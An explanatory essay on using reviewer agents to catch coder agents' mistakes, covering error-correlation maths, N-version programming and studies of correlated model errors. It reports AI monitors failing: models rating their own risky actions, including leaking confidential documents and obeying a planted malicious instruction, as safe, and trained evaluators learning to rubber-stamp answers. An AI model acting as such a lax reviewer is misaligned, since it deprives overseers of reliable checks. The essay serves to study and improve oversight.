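Developers add a reviewer to a team hoping it will catch other agents' mistakes. The reviewer is an independent check if it is no more likely to fail when the agent it reviews has failed. Suppose a coder writes a program to average a list of numbers but overlooks the possibility of an empty list, which would make the program divide by zero. A reviewer helps only if it can recognise this fault and does not share the coder's tendency to overlook empty lists; otherwise it will approve the program. If developers train the reviewer, they must also reward it more for reporting the fault than for letting it pass.

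A reviewer that is a copy of the coder seems least reliable on blind spots, because the weights they share may lead both to overlook the same errors. Training the two copies separately might reduce this overlap, and using a reviewer from a different model family might reduce it further. Neither change by itself makes the reviewer more capable or alters its reward for objecting.

### Seeing the error

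Checking an answer takes some skill, though often less than producing one. Zeng and colleagues had a generator solve mathematics problems and an evaluator return a verdict and a critique. The generator tried again after any verdict other than "correct", up to a limit of three attempts. Before training, the same Qwen3 model played both roles at each size. The evaluator with 1.7 billion parameters objected to only 22 of 987 finished wrong answers, or 2%. The one with 4 billion objected to 464 of 692, or 67%, but also to 137 of 668 correct ones. A separate copy of the weights would not have helped the smaller evaluator, because the copy would have had the same ability. A stronger model would probably have helped, whether or not it came from another developer.

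A capable model can also miss an error because of where the work appears in its context. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the correctness or risk of code and other actions. They compared three ways of asking about the same action. In the first, the user presented the action in a fresh context. In the second, "previous turn", the action appeared as the model's own earlier output, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, "same turn", the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

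In one experiment, GPT-5 rated its own patches for real software issues, and the official tests determined which patches worked. AUROC measures the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one, counting ties as half. GPT-5's AUROC was 0.99 when it rated the patches in a fresh context, 0.92 when they appeared in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it rated them in the same turn. The AUROC fell mainly because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones.

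Some of the other shifts were larger. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction planted in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Letting a model reason at greater length did not consistently reduce the bias.

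Telling a model who wrote the work had little effect. When a fresh prompt attributed an insecure patch to the model itself or to another model, the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other. The conversation format alone wasn't enough to cause the bias either. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even when the prompt presented them as Sonnet's own output. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognise their own answers in some way, but recognition cannot be the whole cause, because GPT-5 ranked its own patches almost perfectly in a fresh context. In the coding tests, the bias was strong only when the model had produced the work and the conversation also placed it among the model's own turns. In some computer-use scenarios, ratings shifted even for actions the model had not produced.

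A reviewer in a team usually has its own context, so it avoids most of this bias even if it shares weights with the coder. A coder that reviews its program later in the same conversation is exposed to the bias. For reducing this bias, opening a new context gives a developer much of the benefit of a second model. The 0.99 needs some caution because it measures how well GPT-5 ranked patches on one selection of tasks. A reviewer that ranks patches well can still approve too many if its threshold for approval is too low.

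### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two agents each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the share is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. The second agent still catches 90% of all faults, but its check matters only for the faults that the first agent missed, and the second agent misses 55% of those.

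With more reviewers, a common approximation is the effective number of independent ones:

n_effective = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This formula compares the precision of an average of n correlated scores with that of an average of independent scores. It shows how quickly the benefit of extra reviewers shrinks, though it doesn't give the exact chance that every reviewer misses a fault. At ρ = 0.5, five reviewers are equivalent to 5 / 3, or about 1.7, independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above 1/ρ = 2.

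| Correlation | Both agents miss | Second misses what the first missed | Worth of five reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 91% | 1.1 |

A weaker reviewer can therefore be the better choice. Suppose a model from another lineage misses 20% of faults, but its misses correlate at only 0.1 with the first agent's. Both then miss 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 3.2% of faults, where 0.3 and 0.4 are the standard deviations of the two agents' misses. The more accurate but more similar reviewer leaves 5.5%. The weaker reviewer's advantage disappears once its correlation reaches about 0.29, and the calculation leaves out false alarms, which a weaker reviewer may raise more often.

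Correlation doesn't require any common weights. It also arises when some faults are harder to notice than others. Suppose 90% of faults are easy, and any reviewer misses them 5% of the time, while the other 10% are hard, and any reviewer misses them 55% of the time. Each reviewer misses 10% overall. Two reviewers who work separately both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. In general, for two equally able reviewers who respond to each fault separately:

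ρ = variance of the miss rate across faults / (p(1 − p))

The same formula applies to two copies of one model in fresh contexts. If the model randomly misses each fault 10% of the time, the miss rate is the same for every fault, so ρ is 0 and a second copy is as good as an unrelated reviewer. If it always misses the same 10% of faults, ρ is 1 and the second copy adds nothing. Yang's trained ANCORA solver was close to the second case. It solved nearly every problem in one benchmark either every time or never, and the correlation between two of its attempts was at least 0.94. The solver was solving problems rather than reviewing, but its results show how little another sample from the same policy can add after training.

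### Separate authors, same faults

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate developers each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version and takes the majority output. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, at least two will fail on the same input only about three times in a million. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and stayed mostly within safety-critical systems because of the cost of writing every version. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have begun experimenting with them again.

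Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. They used 27 such programs and rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, recounts that each program went through a million automated tests and that many failed in the same way on the same inputs.

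Knight and Leveson limited this conclusion to the problem they had set. Extra versions can still help, because a vote can remove failures that the versions don't share. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

Testing can reveal dependence between two programs much more easily than it can establish independence. If each program fails on one input in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both should fail together on one input in 100 million. A million tests without a joint failure would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a joint failure rate of about three in a million, 300 times the predicted rate. Butler and Finelli of NASA argue for a similar reason in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical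 Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where software must almost never fail. They also find the theoretical arguments for that assumption too weak.

Knight and Leveson's programmers all worked from the same specification, and some parts of it were probably harder for everyone. A coder and a tester that read the same problem description are in a similar position. If the description is ambiguous, both may misread it in the same way, even if they use different models. Sharing a base model adds another source of correlated errors.

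### How alike language models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used existing results on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The results covered 349 models and 12,032 questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard, and 71 models and 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM.

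The table also shows how much several features of a pair of models raised or lowered this agreement in the regression, with the other features held constant. The last row combines the separate effects of each model's accuracy with the extra effect when both are accurate.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement when both models were wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
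| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not available |
| Both one standard deviation above average accuracy | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On HELM, accuracy mattered much more than having the same developer. A team that replaces its reviewer with a better model from another company may therefore get a more similar reviewer than expected. Individual pairs also varied widely. Two related Llama models, one of which adds vision, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

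Suppose a reviewer answers each question itself and approves only answers that match its own. A wrong answer passes if the reviewer makes the same mistake. If the reviewer is wrong on 20% of the questions that the first agent got wrong, and 60% of those mistakes match, it approves 12% of the wrong answers. If its mistakes were instead random choices among three wrong options, it would approve 6.7%. The share of mistakes that match doesn't show how often both models are wrong on the same question, which also affects how many wrong answers pass.

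Some of the agreement may also come from the tests. Question writers choose wrong options that look plausible, so different models may pick the same one. If the answer key contains an error, accurate models will tend to agree on an answer that the key marks as wrong, which would make their mistakes look more alike than they are.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that counts all agreement and then subtracts what the models' accuracy would produce by chance:

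κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over the questions. Chance agreement assumes that each model gives the right option its average probability and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones. Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 0.7 on questions with four options. Their chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, then κ = (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25. Independent models score 0 and models that always agree score 1.

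Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models decide, without a reference answer, whether other models' written answers were correct. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Much of this came from accuracy, since good models both resemble good judges and deserve high marks. After controlling for accuracy, they found a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

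Goel and colleagues also found that, among widely used models, more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Two different measures therefore show the same trend, although both rely mainly on multiple-choice questions and on models now more than a year old.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two kinds of newer model as judges. They used about 5,000 human-rated items from seven benchmarks, including essays, dialogues and medical replies. Three of the judges were ordinary language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The other two, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no reasoning. The difference in design gave some reason to expect the two kinds to make different mistakes.

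For each decision model, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 most confident errors from each of seven groups of items rated on a scale, 84 in all, and looked at how the three language models judged them.

| Decision model | Language-model verdicts that repeated the error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| Decider | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% |

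The expected rates are high because they account for each judge's general tendencies, such as scoring too low. Replacing the language models with larger ones from the same companies barely changed the result for Jev (94.8%) and lowered it somewhat for the Decider (79.8%).

Because of this overlap, a second opinion could add little. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that kept a decision model's confident verdicts and passed the doubtful ones to a language model. Even when they used the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold, the system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points with the smaller language models. Pooling the judges' verdicts did not clearly beat the best single judge either, and the main benefit of the combinations was lower cost.

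Some of these errors may be disagreements with uncertain human labels. Among the groups with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters had disagreed. The Decider is less independent of the language models than its design suggests, because it is a fine-tuned Qwen model and its training code takes some labels from a model related to GPT-5.6 Luna. TypeSafe doesn't disclose how it trained Jev.

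The Decider was an exception on learner essays. Its best configuration matched the human label 51.0% of the time, close to the 51.4% rate at which human raters agreed with one another, while the three language models matched it 14.1% to 29.8% of the time. A differently trained judge can therefore be right where others are wrong. But combining the Decider with the language models improved little on the Decider alone, because the language models had few correct verdicts to add.

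None of this work tested a coder and a reviewer that started as copies of one base model and were then trained separately. The nearest evidence, Kim and colleagues' figure for models with the same architecture, suggests that such copies share more mistakes than unrelated models do. Unrelated models still share many, so using a reviewer from a different base model reduces the overlap but does not make the reviewer independent.

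### What the reviewer earns by objecting

Training can make a reviewer ineffective even if it is able to detect errors. Zeng and colleagues trained the generator and evaluator with a shared reward for a correct final answer, using either one shared adapter or a separate adapter for each role. In both arrangements, the trained 1.7-billion-parameter evaluator sent back at least 90% of wrong attempts that were unfinished, meaning they had hit the length limit. The next table shows how many finished first answers each evaluator sent back.

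| Evaluator | Wrong answers, 1.7B | Correct answers, 1.7B | Wrong answers, 4B | Correct answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22 of 987 | 0 of 376 | 464 of 692 | 137 of 668 |
| Trained, separate adapters | 2 of 99 | 0 of 550 | 1 of 11 | 5 of 548 |
| Trained, shared adapter | 12 of 145 | 29 of 544 | 115 of 200 | 474 of 836 |

At 1.7 billion parameters, the reviewer caught few wrong answers under either arrangement. With separate adapters it objected to 2% of them, the same share as before training, and with a shared adapter it objected to 8%. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the reviewer with a shared adapter objected to 2 of 162 wrong answers.

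The 4-billion-parameter model began with a useful ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, but lost most of it in use. With separate adapters, the evaluator approved nearly every finished answer. This did little harm because the generator had learned to finish mainly when it was likely to be right. Only 11 of its finished answers were wrong. With a shared adapter, the evaluator sent back 58% of the wrong answers and 57% of the correct ones, so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether an answer was correct. Some of these rejections may have been unreadable verdicts, which were counted as objections. Each arrangement was trained only once.

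The common reward explains much of this behaviour. Let c be the chance that the current answer is correct, r the chance that another attempt fixes a wrong answer, and l the chance that it spoils a correct one. Approving the answer earns c on average. Sending it back earns:

c(1 − l) + (1 − c)r

Objecting raises the evaluator's expected reward only if (1 − c) × r is larger than c × l. When r is close to zero, the evaluator gains almost nothing by objecting, even if it rates the answer as certain to be wrong.

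When the untrained 4-billion-parameter evaluator objected to finished answers that were wrong, the generator corrected only 41 of them, or about 9%. It also spoiled 37 correct answers, or about 27% of those the evaluator had wrongly questioned. At these rates, objecting to a finished answer helps on average only if the answer has more than about a 75% chance of being wrong. With separate adapters at 1.7 billion parameters, about 31% of the unfinished attempts the evaluator sent back ended in a correct answer, and there was almost nothing to lose by trying again.

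The same calculation helps explain why the shared evaluator objected indiscriminately. By then the generator rarely lost a correct answer when asked to reconsider. Across all 1,412 problems, it corrected 17 finished wrong answers and lost 14 correct ones. A careful evaluator would therefore earn nearly the same reward as one that objected at random.

The evaluators learned to judge when another attempt would be worthwhile, which is a different skill from finding faults. At the two larger model sizes, with separate adapters, Zeng and colleagues replaced the trained evaluator with a rule that retried every unfinished attempt, and accuracy stayed within the margin of error. At 0.6 billion parameters, the evaluator did improve accuracy, but mostly by acting as a second solver rather than a reviewer. In 344 of 408 rescued cases, it had stated the correct answer before the generator did.

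Giving the roles separate weights does not remove this incentive, because the reward is the same. A trained reviewer from another developer would face it too, although nobody has tested this in Zeng and colleagues' workflow. MALT creates a similar incentive because it scores a critique by how often the refiner then reaches the right answer, so a correct objection that the refiner cannot use counts as a bad one.

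A more direct approach is to reward the reviewer for judging answers correctly. The correct answer is available during training, so the program can give the reviewer 1 for approving a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The reward would not depend on whether the generator can fix the fault. Zeng and colleagues did not try this for the evaluator, so its effect on their teams is unknown.

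Such a reward needs balancing. With separate adapters at 1.7 billion parameters, 550 of the 649 finished first answers were correct, so a reviewer that approved all of them would have been right 85% of the time. Rewarding every objection would instead encourage the reviewer to object too often, much as Park and colleagues' generator could earn too much by abstaining. One remedy is to give correct and wrong answers equal total weight, so that approving everything or rejecting everything earns only half of the maximum reward.

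The reviewer must also object often enough during training to learn from its objections. Suppose GRPO samples eight verdicts on the same wrong answer, and each has a 2% chance of being an objection. About 15% of such groups will contain at least one objection (1 − 0.98⁸). In the other 85%, all eight verdicts earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Warming up the reviewer on examples of good objections, or training it first on answers with obvious faults, could give it a better start.

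An accurate tester writes tests that correct programs pass and faulty programs fail. Zhao and colleagues' tester earns most of its local reward when a correct solution passes its test. This discourages wrong tests but doesn't by itself encourage demanding ones, because a test that any program would pass can still earn that reward. Rewarding the tester only when a known correct program passes and a known faulty program fails would cover both requirements. The faulty programs should include the coder's own mistakes, since the tester must learn to catch them.

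Developers can also freeze the reviewer, so that it keeps the ability it started with, as the 4-billion-parameter evaluator would have done. The risk then comes from the agent under review. If that agent is rewarded for approval instead of correct work, it can learn to produce whatever the reviewer mistakenly accepts.

### When a reviewer with the same weights still helps

A reviewer on the same model can catch faults that the first agent missed by chance. Suppose a model misses 10% of faults, half because it never notices them and half through slips that vary from one attempt to the next. A second look in a fresh context cuts the misses to about 5.3%, and a third cuts them to about 5.0%. Further looks add almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining faults are ones the model never notices. Reviewing in the same conversation would probably work less well, given Khullar and colleagues'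 results.

Tools help with some of the faults that remain. When a reviewer runs a program, the output doesn't depend on what the model believes about the code. If a tool generates random lists of every length, including zero, it will expose the averaging program's division by zero even though neither agent thought of an empty list. If the reviewer chooses the inputs instead, it may forget about empty lists and never try one. If the tester also writes the expected outputs, as in Zhao and colleagues' workflow, it may misread the task in the same way as the coder and miss the error. Checking outputs against a general rule is safer where one exists. For example, an average must lie between the smallest and largest numbers in the list.

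Checking an answer can also be easier than producing it. Solving a 4×4 Sudoku takes some search, but checking a solution only requires confirming that each row, column and block contains the numbers 1 to 4. A model that often fails to solve the puzzle can still check it reliably, or write a short program that does. This advantage depends on having an explicit rule for what counts as correct. The reviewer has no such rule when judging whether an essay is good or what an ambiguous instruction means, and Rao and Callison-Burch found different models making the same mistakes on these kinds of judgement.

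The reviewer's independence also depends on what it reads. If it sees the coder's reasoning, it may repeat an error in it. If it sees only the requirements and the finished program, it has to work out for itself what the program should do, but it loses information that might have helped. This is an inference from how context works, and the experiments described here do not test it.

A reviewer with the same weights is therefore most useful when errors are mainly slips, or when the check relies on a tool or rule outside the model. A model of different lineage is more useful when the check depends on judgement, provided it is capable enough and makes different mistakes. Either reviewer should be measured by how many of the team's own faults it catches. Testing it on planted faults, or on faults made by another model, can overstate its ability, as Khullar and colleagues' tests with other models'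 code showed. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, a reviewer that caught 90% of all faults would catch only 45% of those the first agent had missed.
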